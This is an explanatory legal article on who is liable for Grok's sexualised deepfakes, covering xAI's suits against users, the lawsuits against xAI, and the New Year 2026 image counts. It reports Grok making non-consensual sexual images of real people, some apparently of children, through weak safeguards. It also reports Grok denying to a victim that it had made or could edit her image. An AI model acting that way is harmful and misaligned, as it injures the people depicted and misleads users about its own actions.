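# Who is liable for what Grok generates: xAI's suit against a user and the suits against xAI

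## Grok, xAI and the ways a court can assign liability for an image

xAI, a company that Elon Musk founded in 2023, makes Grok, a chatbot that also generates and edits images and video. Grok can alter a photograph of a real person, and some users have used it to make sexual images of people who never agreed to them, children among them. On 14 July 2026 xAI sued one alleged user of this kind, Terry Harwood of South Carolina, for breaking its terms of service, the contract a user accepts in order to use Grok. Harwood faces separate criminal charges, and the law presumes him innocent. By then xAI was a defendant too. Baltimore and the British MP Jess Asato, among others, were suing it on the ground that the company must answer for what Grok generates.

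The position that the user is responsible and the position that xAI is responsible are mostly compatible in law, because a user can break a contract and commit a crime with a product that its maker should never have released in that form. The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* treats the two positions as opposites, which they are as public relations.

### The companies

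The court papers use half a dozen names for what is largely one business. Musk bought Twitter in late 2022 and renamed it X the following year. xAI acquired X on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public. The filing also describes X as "a foundational distribution and data engine" for SpaceX's AI products, a phrase that plaintiffs who want to treat Grok and X as a single operation will probably find useful.

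By July 2026 xAI had become SpaceXAI, although it sued Harwood as xAI, according to Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. In October Musk announced that he would rename it SpaceXSI, following President Trump's push to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). Virginia and Oregon's November complaints named two "SpaceX Super Intelligence" entities, which *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) identifies as the former xAI companies.

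Plaintiffs have also sued different companies. In Lieff Cabraser's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 16 March, three Tennessee teenagers sued only X.AI Corp. and its subsidiary X.AI LLC, the companies behind Grok. Eight days later, the City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026) added X Corp., which runs the social network, and SpaceX. The law treats each company as a separate person, so a parent company does not owe its subsidiary's debts just because it owns the shares. A plaintiff who wants SpaceX's money has to show that SpaceX itself took part, or persuade a court to disregard the separation, which courts seldom do. This is harder for Baltimore because its main figures come from the weeks around New Year 2026, and SpaceX did not own xAI until February. SpaceX has nonetheless warned investors that inquiries into sexually abusive AI images could bring it lawsuits and liability, as The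 Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reported.

### From a prompt to a shared image

Suppose someone uploads an ordinary photograph of another person and asks Grok to sexualise it. At this point only the user has acted. If the person in the photograph is a child, the user is asking for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which includes generated sexual images of real children, and may already be guilty of an attempted crime. The request also breaks xAI's rules. On X the user does not need a copy of the photograph. Baltimore describes an "edit image" button that works on existing posts, and users can also tag the @grok account in a reply.

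Whether the user receives an image depends on decisions xAI made beforehand. A filter can reject the prompt before the model runs. If the model produces an image, a second filter, usually a classifier that recognises forbidden pictures, can withhold it. The teenagers' lawyers at Lieff Cabraser call both filters industry standard. They also list precautions such as removing sexual material from the training data, paying outsiders to attack the safeguards before release, and giving the model standing instructions that users cannot see. A company that skipped these steps, or did them badly, could face claims for negligence or defective design.

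xAI maintains that it has both filters. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, quotes a company statement from November that its classifiers "screen every prompt before an image is generated and check every output after". Oregon alleges that Grok lacked adequate filtering. These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The company was describing its system in November 2026, whereas much of Oregon's case concerns the previous winter, and a filter can exist without being adequate.

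The model makes the picture between the two filters. The teenagers' complaint describes the usual method, diffusion, in which a model starts with visual static and refines it step by step into a coherent image. The user controls none of those steps beyond the original prompt, so the complaint concludes that the image is "in a technical sense, the model's own creation". Grok may work somewhat differently. The same complaint quotes xAI's December 2024 announcement of an "autoregressive" image model, which builds a picture piece by piece, predicting each piece from those before it. The legal argument still applies, since the user does not choose the pieces either. But xAI can reply that nothing would have appeared without the user's photograph and request. Much of the litigation depends on which of these facts a court considers more important.

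Images are often generated on the developer's servers, and the lawyers add that many developers' systems keep a copy. That is presumably why the teenagers accuse xAI of possessing CSAM as well as producing it. The user may not even be using an xAI service. The teenagers allege that xAI licensed its technology to other companies, which sold access through their own apps. This would make those companies possible defendants too.

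In the Grok app or on the website, Grok sends an image to the user who asked for it. On X, the company's @grok account can publish the image as a public reply. Ohio Doe, a plaintiff in a suit against xAI, said Grok publicly posted at least six altered images of her within about two days of her posting a photograph, KQED reported. The images of another plaintiff in the same case never appeared on X. Ohio Doe alleges that xAI both made and published the images of her, while the other plaintiff's claim against xAI has to rest on the company making the images or delivering them to a user.

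Finally, other people share the image. Anyone who knowingly passes on CSAM commits a crime. Anyone who passes on a non-consensual intimate image may also commit a crime or face a civil suit. Such an image is a sexual image of a real person, genuine or generated, that was made or shared without that person's consent. X Corp. is involved at this stage as the host. Silverman reports, from Oregon's complaint, that Grok and X together had about 550 million monthly active users in the year to March 2026, of whom roughly 117 million used Grok's AI features.

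### The legal routes

Only criminal liability can lead to prison. Prosecutors must prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, and for the relevant offences they generally have to prove what the accused knew or intended. A user's prompt may be strong evidence of intent, but knowledge or intent is harder to prove against a company, because knowing that a tool can produce illegal images differs from knowing about a particular image. The other forms of liability are civil. The person suing usually wants money or a court order, and generally needs to show only that the claim is more likely true than not.

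xAI sued Harwood for breach of contract. To win such a claim, a company has to show that an agreement existed, that the user broke it and that the company lost something as a result. *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (Brittain) reports that xAI wants damages and a permanent ban on his using Grok. A contract ordinarily binds only the people who agreed to it, and someone whose photograph a stranger uploaded may never have accepted any terms.

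Such a person can sue for negligence, but must show that the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care, breached it, and thereby caused the harm. xAI's emphasis on users bears on causation, because a deliberate crime by somebody else can break the link between a company's carelessness and the injury. It usually does not if a careful company would have guarded against that crime, so plaintiffs emphasize how foreseeable the misuse was.

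A design defect claim focuses on the product rather than the company's conduct. The plaintiff argues that the design was unreasonably dangerous, whatever the user did with it. California courts ask either whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether the risks of the design outweighed its benefits. A safer alternative design counts heavily in the second test, which is why the teenagers list other companies' precautions. They plead the claim twice, once as negligence and once as strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness.

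Privacy and likeness claims protect a person's control of their own image. The teenagers rely on a California statute that prohibits knowingly using someone's likeness in products or advertising without consent. The statute fits a company that sells altered pictures better than a user who makes one in private, though xAI can object that it never chose whose face to use. Other privacy claims cover intrusion into someone's private life or a false and offensive portrayal of them.

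Public nuisance and consumer protection claims both treat the harm as a public one. Public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, and a private person who sues for it normally has to show an injury different in kind from everyone else's. Consumer protection law forbids deceptive or unfair business practices. Baltimore relies on its own consumer ordinance, contrasting the published rules of xAI and X with what Grok allegedly produced. A city suing under consumer protection law need not prove who typed a given prompt, so the user's guilt is nearly irrelevant. The drawback for victims is that civil penalties go to the public authority.

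Some statutes also give victims their own right to sue. Under a federal provision known as Masha's Law, people who were victims of certain sexual crimes as children can claim either their actual losses or a fixed $150,000. The teenagers bring three claims under it, for production, distribution and possession of CSAM, and a fourth under a trafficking statute that covers those who knowingly benefit from a trafficking venture. Victims who choose the fixed sum do not have to prove the dollar amount of their losses. But they must still prove that the defendant committed the underlying crime, including the knowledge it requires, and that may be the hardest part of the complaint to prove against xAI.

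### When user and maker are both liable

None of these routes requires a court to hold only one party liable. A jury could find that a user deliberately made an illegal image and that xAI negligently made it easy. More than two parties could also be liable. Michigan Public (2026) reported that by July 2026 the teenagers' suit also named Stability AI, another developer of image models.

States differ on how much each defendant has to pay. For example, a jury in a negligence case might award $1 million, with $200,000 for measurable losses such as therapy and lost wages and $800,000 for suffering, and assign 70% of the fault to the user and 30% to the maker. In California, each defendant can be liable for all of the measurable losses but only for its own share of the suffering, so the plaintiff could collect $440,000 from the maker, which is the full $200,000 plus 30% of the $800,000. In Texas,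 a defendant with half the fault or less generally owes only its own percentage, which here is $300,000, but a maker with 51% of the fault could owe the full $1 million.

If the user has no money, the plaintiff can collect only what the maker owes. Blaming the user can therefore save xAI a lot of money even in a case it loses, and plaintiffs have a financial reason to care which state's law applies.

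### Section 230

Before any jury divides fault, xAI may argue that Section 230, a federal statute passed in 1996, bars some of the claims. The statute generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. Its central sentence, which EFF's *Section 230* (2019) quotes, forbids courts to treat an online service or its users as the "publisher or speaker" of material from "another information content provider". If a user writes a defamatory post on X, the person it defames can sue the user but generally not X Corp. The protection has exceptions, including one for federal criminal law.

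The phrase "another information content provider" in *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (1996) limits the protection to other people's content. The statute defines an information content provider as any person or entity "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. The words "in part" mean that one item can have several providers, including a service that helped create it. Whether xAI is a provider when Grok turns a user's photograph into a new image is disputed.

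### What a ruling decides

Most of what the public knows about these cases comes from complaints, which contain the plaintiff's allegations before the other side has tested them. This applies equally to xAI's account of Harwood and Baltimore's account of xAI.

Many early rulings are procedural and don't decide whether that account is true. Since November 2024, X has had a term directing users to sue it in northern Texas, according to KQED. A judge who enforces such a term decides only where the case will continue. Certifying a class lets many people sue together but doesn't decide whether their claims are valid.

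A ruling on a motion to dismiss is easy to misread because the judge assumes the plaintiff's alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would support a valid claim. If the motion fails, the case goes on and the plaintiff still has to prove those facts. If it succeeds, the judge may have settled an important point of law, for instance that Section 230 bars the claim, without anyone having established what Grok did.

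A decision on the merits determines whether the defendant is liable, usually after a trial or after a judge concludes that the evidence leaves no real factual dispute. A settlement normally ends the case without such a decision. If a defendant never answers, the court can treat the factual allegations as admitted and enter a default judgment, which is binding. xAI could win by default if Harwood did not contest its suit, but that would be poor evidence of how a court would rule against a user who did.

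## August 2025 to January 2026: the images, and xAI's first statements blaming users

xAI's suit and the suits against it both depend on what Grok could do on a given date, and on what the company knew by then. The dates are fairly firm, because xAI and X Corp. had to explain themselves to Canada's privacy regulator. According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), Grok could generate images from August 2024. In March 2025 xAI let people on X ask the @grok account for an image in a public thread, and about a month later it let them ask for edits to existing pictures. In July it moved Grok to a new model, Grok Imagine, which was better at preserving a person's face through an edit. So by the summer of 2025 Grok could already alter a stranger's photograph in public and keep the stranger recognisable.

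### Spicy Mode

In early August 2025 xAI gave Grok Imagine, which Musk described as "optimized for maximum fun", a video setting called "Spicy". PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* (2025) reported that users could generate nudity with a little effort and that xAI's safeguards were unclear. RAINN's *Grok’s ‘Spicy’ AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse* quotes Jess Weatherbed of The Verge, whose first attempt produced topless videos of Taylor Swift, although Weatherbed had not asked for nudity. Ticong's *From Taylor to Scarlett* (2025) noted that rival video generators had safeguards against this.

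xAI did not offer the setting for real photographs that users uploaded, so the people most exposed at this stage were probably celebrities, whose faces the model could already produce. Fifteen consumer groups nevertheless asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate. Their letter, which The Verge's *Consumer safety groups are demanding an FTC investigation into Grok’s ‘Spicy’ mode* (2025) covered on 14 August, warned that extending the setting to uploaded photographs would be worse still. Plaintiffs who need to show that xAI could have foreseen the misuse have here a public warning from four months before it happened.

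The Commissioner's chronology points to image editing on X as the feature people used to undress women in images that winter. Some later coverage, including Desmarais (2026) for Euronews, attributes this to Spicy Mode instead. The difference matters for a design defect claim because the plaintiff has to identify the design that caused the harm.

### Editing other people's photographs

On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures that other people had posted. The button took users to Grok's website, where they could edit the picture and then download or post the result. Musk announced the feature on 24 December. Harrison Dupré (2026) pointed out in *Live Coverage* that the person who had posted the original did not have to agree to the edit or even know about it.

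The Commissioner found that the problem arose mainly through the @grok account. Harrison Dupré cites an analysis by the newsletter Garbage Day, which found that users were getting sexualised edits from Grok between 20 and 22 December, before the button existed.

Musk joined in on 31 December, sharing a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another that combined a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 images that the @grok account posted in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from that date, about fourteen times as many.

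The button had been live for most of the quieter period, so it can't explain the jump alone. Conger and colleagues connect the jump to Musk's posts, and the timing fits. But Harrison Dupré says the trend took off between 28 and 31 December, so Musk may have amplified something that was already growing. The count also leaves out anything people made with the button and kept private.

Musk also reposted an edited picture of Bill Gates, according to Deepfake Watch's *Blame the User, Not the Bot* (2026), and on 2 January responded to the controversy with a laughing emoji. Four days later X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced record engagement on the site without mentioning the images. Musk broke no obvious law by sharing a picture of himself, but his posts advertised Grok's ability to alter photographs of real people at a time when strangers were using it to alter photographs of people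 who had not agreed.

### The January limits and what still worked

On 8 January xAI stopped people without a paid X subscription from generating images through the @grok account. Most reports give the date as Friday 9 January, when most users noticed. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the separate Grok app still made pictures for free, and Tech Brew (2026), citing The Verge, reported that non-paying users on X could still use the edit button.

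One argument for the paywall was that subscribers leave payment details, so xAI could identify anyone who misused the feature. Henry Ajder, a British deepfakes expert, told Fortune (2026) that this was unconvincing, because people can give false information and use temporary payment methods. xAI had earlier used similar reasoning in its privacy risk assessment for Grok, which limited what people could do without logging in so that bad actors would need an account that xAI could ban. The Commissioner found that the assessment rated the risk of occasional sexualised deepfakes as "low" and never considered that large numbers of users might make them.

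xAI also told the Commissioner that from 8 January it blocked the @grok account from making sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people, subscribers included. Harrison Dupré reported the opposite for 9 January, that subscribers could carry on as before, and X announced such a block only on 14 January. There is some evidence for xAI's version. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal attire in 53% of a sample from around New Year, and the group's later sample, from 13 and 14 January, put the share near 10%. A partial block would produce that drop. So might the paywall, if the users who left were the ones making most of these requests.

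The 14 January announcement applied to all users, including paying subscribers. DW reported that X said the @grok account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, and that X would block users from generating such images in places where they are illegal. X also said only subscribers could now create or edit images, but The Washington Times (2026) found that the edit button still worked for free users the next afternoon. Conger and colleagues found that the account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still edited images to show women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

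xAI told the Commissioner that it had extended the same protections to the app and website on 14 January. Nine Reuters reporters tested the chatbot on 14 to 16 January and again on 27 and 28 January, using clothed photographs of themselves and one another. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* carries their results: sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second. The reporters often stated outright that the person had not consented. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests. The reporters wrote their prompts as a test, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use, but they do show that Grok's safeguards failed against plain requests.

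By the spring, Grok was producing much less intimate imagery of real people in public. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) examined 50,041 public conversations from 19 February to 27 March in which Grok produced an image. A model flagged 2,643 of them, and a human reviewer confirmed that in 1,526, or 3.05% of all the conversations, the user had explicitly asked for intimate imagery of a real person and received it. The share falls to 2.94% without the 57 cases in which users presented themselves as the person pictured. Fontana and colleagues could not verify consent in any of the cases.

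In their data, only 839 accounts made the confirmed requests, and the nine most active made a fifth of those requests. This supports xAI's view that a small number of people cause much of the harm, but it also raises the question of why X, which could see the same public posts, had not stopped those nine sooner.

### The estimate of three million images

The best-known figure for the New Year period comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that researches online abuse. Musk sued the group in 2023 over its earlier research on X; a court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. The CCDH randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made on X between 29 December and 8 January, and used AI to help classify them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the CCDH's table,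 which lists 12,995 sexualised images in the sample, including 101 that probably show children.

The CCDH got its estimates by multiplying each share of the sample by the total number of images. The 12,995 images are 64.975% of the sample, and 64.975% of 4.6 million is about 2.99 million. The CCDH published 3,002,712, so it must have used a more exact total of about 4.62 million. The 101 images are 0.505% of the sample, and 0.505% of that total is the published 23,338.

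Over eleven days, or 15,840 minutes, the average was 189.6 sexualised images a minute and one of a child every 40.7 seconds. These round to the 190 a minute and 41 seconds given in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Conger and colleagues place about 4.4 million images in the last nine days, so the actual rate must have been well below average at first.

With a sample of 20,000 images, the main estimate has a sampling error of only about 30,000 images either way at the 95% confidence level. The estimate for children rests on 101 images, so its range at the same level is roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Classification errors could matter more. If the process wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the other images as a sexualised child, about 20 of the 101 would be errors, while any images it missed would raise the true figure.

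The definition is a bigger problem for anyone using these numbers in court. The CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or with fluid meant to look sexual. Many such images are legal. A bikini picture of an adult can be humiliating without breaking any law. Reuters noted that the Take It Down Act, a US statute on intimate images, could apply to the full nudity and explicit sex acts that its reporters had not requested. A picture of a child in swimwear may or may not meet the legal definition of CSAM.

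The CCDH's report also did not say how many of the images were made without consent, according to an AFP story on SpaceDaily. It counted images rather than people, so one person could account for dozens. But the estimate covers only X and leaves out images people made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

Other counts make the general scale hard to dispute. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to analyse 525,000 images from the first week of January, checked a selection by hand, and estimated conservatively that 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, sexualised women. They did not count men or children. AI Forensics' 53% falls between this estimate and the CCDH's 65%. AI Forensics also judged that 2% of the images it examined showed someone who looked 18 or younger, but that share includes images that were not sexualised, so it does not contradict the CCDH's 0.5%.

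*Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research* (Gilmour, 2026) reported that 29 of the 101 images of children were still publicly accessible on X on 15 January. That number may prove more useful to plaintiffs than the much larger total, because it counts particular pictures that X Corp. was still hosting a week after the sampling period ended.

### "The same consequences"

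xAI told the Commissioner that it began investigating on 28 December, when it learned what people were using Grok for. In public it was silent for days. The @grok account did post an apology for a sexualised image of two young girls, but a user had prompted it, as Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) explained. That makes it poor evidence of what anyone at xAI believed, since another prompt could have produced a denial. The account also posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards", according to Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*.

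On Saturday 3 January, X Safety, the official account of X's safety team, wrote that people who got Grok to produce illegal material would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". Musk used nearly the same words that day. The statement threatened users with suspension and possible legal action but announced no change to Grok, as *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* observed.

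The warning to users was fair enough, but its comparison with uploading also helps xAI, because it leaves out the company's own part in making the picture and, on X, publishing it.

*Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster* (Salvaggio, 2026) made this reply on 7 January and added that Photoshop does not publish its users' work. Salvaggio also listed some of xAI's design choices. In its published standing instructions, xAI told the model that "teenage" or "girl" in a prompt did not necessarily mean underage. Grok also labelled some images as not safe for work and posted them anyway. The labelling is probably Salvaggio's best evidence, because a system that could label an image as sexual could also have withheld it. Salvaggio conceded that the law on these questions was unsettled.

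Imran Ahmed, the CCDH's chief executive, also said that Musk was "hyping the product even when it was clear" how people were using it. Ahmed blamed the industry's incentives more than Musk personally.

On 14 January Musk went further and denied knowing of any naked images of minors that Grok had made: "Literally zero." Musk wrote that Grok acted only on users' prompts and refused illegal requests, and that xAI would immediately fix the bug if "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts" produced something unexpected. Read literally, the denial covers only naked images that Musk knew of, so it could be true even if all 23,338 of the CCDH's images exist. It is harder to reconcile with Wired's report, which Harrison Dupré had listed under 9 January, that Grok's website was generating graphic sexual imagery that included apparent children.

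Hacking explains only some of the images. xAI told the Commissioner that "adversarial users" had deliberately worked around its safeguards, and some surely did, but the Reuters reporters got sexualised images of adults that same week simply by asking. As for fixing bugs immediately, the Commissioner noted that the companies took more than ten days from 28 December to introduce their main technical measures.

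xAI later put the argument to the Commissioner in legal terms: "users bear primary responsibility for the content that they generate", and under privacy law it is the user who collects and discloses the pictured person's information. The Commissioner disagreed, because xAI and X Corp. had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially. By then xAI had also begun making its case against users in court. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI on 15 January over images of her, and xAI responded by suing St. Clair for breaking its terms of service.

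## January to September 2026: suits by adult women, and xAI's suit against one of them

xAI's suit against St. Clair is about where she sued. It doesn't accuse her of generating anything with Grok, so it has little to do with the company's argument that users are responsible for images. But it belongs to a dispute that took up much of 2026 in the women's cases, over whether xAI's critics must bring their claims in Texas.

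### St. Clair's suit in New York

Ashley St. Clair, a conservative influencer, sued xAI in a New York state court on 15 January 2026. She alleges that Grok turned real photographs of her, some from her childhood, into sexual images that circulated on X, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). She told Fortune (2026) that X users were using pictures from her profile.

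St. Clair also says she asked publicly and privately for the images to be removed, and that xAI failed to take them down. If she can prove this, it helps her show that xAI knew about the images. xAI can plausibly say it didn't know what one user among millions had typed, but it would find it much harder to say it didn't know about a picture after the woman in it had complained.

MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026) lists defective design, manufacturing and marketing, negligence and unjust enrichment among her claims, and The Verge also reports a public nuisance claim. The marketing claim looks weak, since such claims usually concern missing warnings, and a warning to Grok's users would have done little to protect a woman whose photograph one of them had uploaded.

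Her lawyer, Carrie Goldberg, has long brought product claims against technology companies, partly to get around Section 230. The complaint calls Grok's output "xAI's own creation".

xAI moved the case to federal court in Manhattan the same day. A New York state court can't send a case to Texas, only dismiss it, whereas one federal court can transfer a case to another. St. Clair had asked for an order stopping xAI from making more images of her. The federal court refused to grant one immediately but told xAI to explain why it should not do so later, as Mealey's' *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI’s Removal* (2026) reported. It also asked why the case shouldn't go to Texas.

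### How a forum selection clause works

The Texas question arose from a forum selection clause, a contract term that sets which courts must hear disputes. PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid* (2026) quotes two versions of the clause from Grok's terms of service. The 2025 version sends disputes "exclusively" to the state and federal courts in Tarrant County, Texas. The version in force since 10 April 2026 names the federal Northern District of Texas and the state courts of Wichita and Tarrant Counties.

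To enforce the clause in federal court, the defendant has to ask the judge for a transfer under a statute, section 1404(a), as *Williams v. X Corp* (2025) explains in a ruling about X's own terms. Without a clause, the judge weighs the convenience of the parties and witnesses and gives some weight to the plaintiff's choice of court. If there is a valid clause, the judge disregards those considerations. Under *Atlantic Marine*, a 2013 Supreme Court decision, only public interests such as court congestion can then count against the transfer, and they rarely prevail.

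A transfer to Texas could also change how much of a jury's award xAI has to pay when a user shares the fault. Under *Atlantic Marine*, if a plaintiff sued in breach of a valid forum-selection clause, the court that receives the case uses its own state's rules to choose the governing law.

Courts nearly always enforce a valid clause, so plaintiffs mostly argue that they never agreed to it. That argument was hard for St. Clair to make because she conceded that she had seen the terms. Judge Andrew L. Carter Jr. enforced the clause on 23 June. She petitioned the federal appeals court in New York for a writ of mandamus, an order that appeals courts occasionally use to correct a lower judge before a case ends. In July the judge declined to delay the transfer while the petition was pending, finding that she had not shown it was likely to succeed, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer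 Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026).

X chose northern Texas although its headquarters, in Bastrop, are outside that district. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, called the choice "a form of judge shopping" in KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026). X did not answer KQED's questions about it. Transnational Litigation Blog's *X Has a New Forum Selection Clause* reports no known American case deciding what a court should do if a company drafted a clause choosing a US court in order to reach sympathetic judges.

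### xAI's suit against St. Clair

On the day St. Clair sued, xAI sued her in the Northern District of Texas, case number 7:26-cv-00005. Judge Reed O'Connor is presiding over the case. KQED notes that O'Connor has presided over two other Musk-related suits and, according to NPR, disclosed Tesla stock in 2023, though Tesla is not a party to this case.

xAI's theory is that St. Clair promised to sue only in the agreed courts and broke that promise by suing in New York. It wants a money judgment of an undisclosed amount, as Hoodline (2026) reported, citing The Guardian. The obvious loss for xAI to claim is what it spent on lawyers in New York. American litigants usually pay their own lawyers whoever wins, but some federal courts in California have allowed a company to recover such fees as damages for breach of a forum selection clause.

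In April St. Clair asked O'Connor to dismiss the suit. She called it "jurisdictional bullying" and accused xAI of using the clause to pre-empt her own case, according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v St Clair* (2026). The timing partly supports her accusation, since xAI sued before any judge had considered whether the clause applied to her claims.

Carter's June ruling strengthens xAI's position that she had agreed to the clause. But it also gave xAI the transfer it wanted, so the Texas suit can achieve little apart from money. xAI still asked O'Connor on 10 August to let the suit continue, as Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* reported. No ruling on her request had emerged by early December.

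Even a modest award could deter other people from suing in their home courts, because they might have to pay xAI's legal fees just for suing there. The indemnity clause in the same terms creates a separate and potentially larger risk.

### The class action and its eleven claims

On 23 January a South Carolina woman, suing as Jane Doe, filed a proposed class action against X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC in the Northern District of California (No. 5:26-cv-00772). According to Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), Doe posted a clothed photograph of herself on X on 2 January and found the next morning that the @grok account had publicly posted an altered version showing her in a revealing bikini.

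Doe reported the picture several times a day, and X removed it on the third day, after more than a hundred people had viewed it. She also complained to Grok. In its replies, Grok denied that it had made the picture or could edit images, and apologised for what had happened to her.

The complaint makes eleven claims, each of which needs a reason to hold xAI liable for a picture that somebody else requested.

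| Claim | What Doe pleads | Why xAI is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | Grok had no check on consent, posted its own edits and could not delete them on request | xAI could foresee the misuse and had affordable safer designs |
| Manufacturing defect, as an alternative | Grok had the defect when xAI released it | The fault existed before any user typed a prompt |
| Negligence | X already hosted many sexual deepfakes when xAI added Grok's image tools | xAI owed a duty of care to people whose photographs Grok alters |
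| Public nuisance | xAI released "spicy" features on X without adequate safeguards | The release put the public at risk, whoever wrote a given prompt |
| Appropriation of likeness | xAI used people's likenesses to sell Grok without consent or payment | xAI took the commercial benefit |
| California right of publicity | Sexual images drove demand for paid plans | xAI knowingly used the likenesses to win customers |
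| Defamation | The picture had no mark showing that it was fake | @grok published a false picture of Doe |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | xAI omitted safeguards and did not stop when the harm was apparent | xAI disregarded a high risk of severe distress |
| Intrusion into private affairs | Grok depicted people's bodies in ways they had not agreed to | xAI's deliberate design choices caused the intrusion |
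| Privacy under California's constitution | People lost control over the alteration and spread of their images | Grok did both the altering and the spreading |
| Unfair competition | xAI profited from a harmful practice that had reasonable alternatives | The statute targets the business practice and requires no proof of intent or carelessness |

A user asked for the picture, but xAI's model made it and the @grok account posted it, and several claims rely on that posting. xAI can answer that the account automatically carries out users' requests, but this position is harder to defend than a social network's when a user uploads a finished picture. The proposed class likewise covers people in the United States of whom Grok both created and disseminated sexualised or revealing images without their consent.

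The same fact makes Doe's defamation claim harder to prove, though, because she has to show that viewers would take the picture as real, and xAI can point out that it came from an account called @grok. Doe answers that the picture itself had no label and that anyone could save it and share it elsewhere.

The likeness claims face a different problem, because Grok made Doe's picture during the two weeks when X users could edit images for free. The complaint compares that period to a free trial for the subscriptions xAI sold afterwards, but Doe still has to connect her own likeness to a sale or an advertisement. If she succeeds, the California statute provides at least $750 per person, so 10,000 class members could claim $7.5 million without proving individual losses.

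The manufacturing claim is probably the weakest. Such a claim normally covers an item that differs from its design, such as a cracked bottle, but Doe mostly alleges that Grok worked as xAI built it. The unfair competition claim requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property, which may be why Doe reports missing about five hours of work without pay.

Design defect and negligence fit the facts better, although xAI may dispute that software like Grok is a "product". Doe's evidence includes Grok's standing instructions, which xAI itself published. One line states that, by default, the model has "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content". A separate safety instruction forbids CSAM but, according to the complaint, doesn't forbid deepfakes of women.

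The complaint concludes that xAI "expressly programmed" Grok to make any adult sexual content a user wanted. That conclusion is too strong, because a permissive instruction doesn't rule out a filter elsewhere in the system. But the instruction does make it harder for xAI to attribute all the images to users who bypassed its safeguards.

Doe also cites a post of 24 July 2025, eleven days before Grok Imagine launched, in which a senior employee wrote that xAI "urgently" needed people for its safety team. She alleges that xAI's January limits reduced such images in Britain but did nothing in the United States. In The New York Times' tests, @grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis, which suggests that her claim about the United States is exaggerated. But a jury may still wonder why xAI couldn't block the images there if it could in Britain.

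### Whether the terms bind someone who never used Grok

Grok's terms generally don't bind a person who never accepted them. Courts sometimes enforce a forum selection clause against someone who didn't sign the contract, if that person is closely tied to a signer or claims a benefit under the contract. The victim of a stranger's prompt doesn't meet either condition.

Grok's terms may not bind even people who use it. In *Skaggs v. X.AI*, a separate suit about the privacy of users' queries, Judge Beth Labson Freeman ruled on 13 August that the terms did not bind a man who had opened an account and used it repeatedly. The notice of the terms was in grey type at the bottom of a black sign-up page, well away from the buttons, and Freeman called its font "notably timid in both size and color". The notice on the chat page was no better placed. Goldman, in *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, considered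 the notice clearly deficient and the fixes "trivially easy", so xAI could probably bind future users by redesigning one or both pages.

The notice on the chat page also said that anyone messaging Grok agreed to the terms. Under that wording, a woman who had never generated an image could arguably accept xAI's contract by messaging Grok to complain about one. Doe did complain to Grok, but she used the interface on X rather than the chat page.

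In the class action, xAI relied on X's terms instead. By then there were four plaintiffs, three of whom used X. xAI said that each of these users had twice clicked "Got it" on a notice of updated terms and had kept using X through June. It also said that three judges in the same district had already enforced X's clause. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshot of either sign-up screen and had not specified which plaintiff saw which screen. One plaintiff, a man from New Jersey, had joined in March 2009, when X's terms did not bind users to later revisions.

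The fourth plaintiff, Roe, is not alleged to be an X user, and her images never appeared on X, so xAI had no obvious contract to enforce against her.

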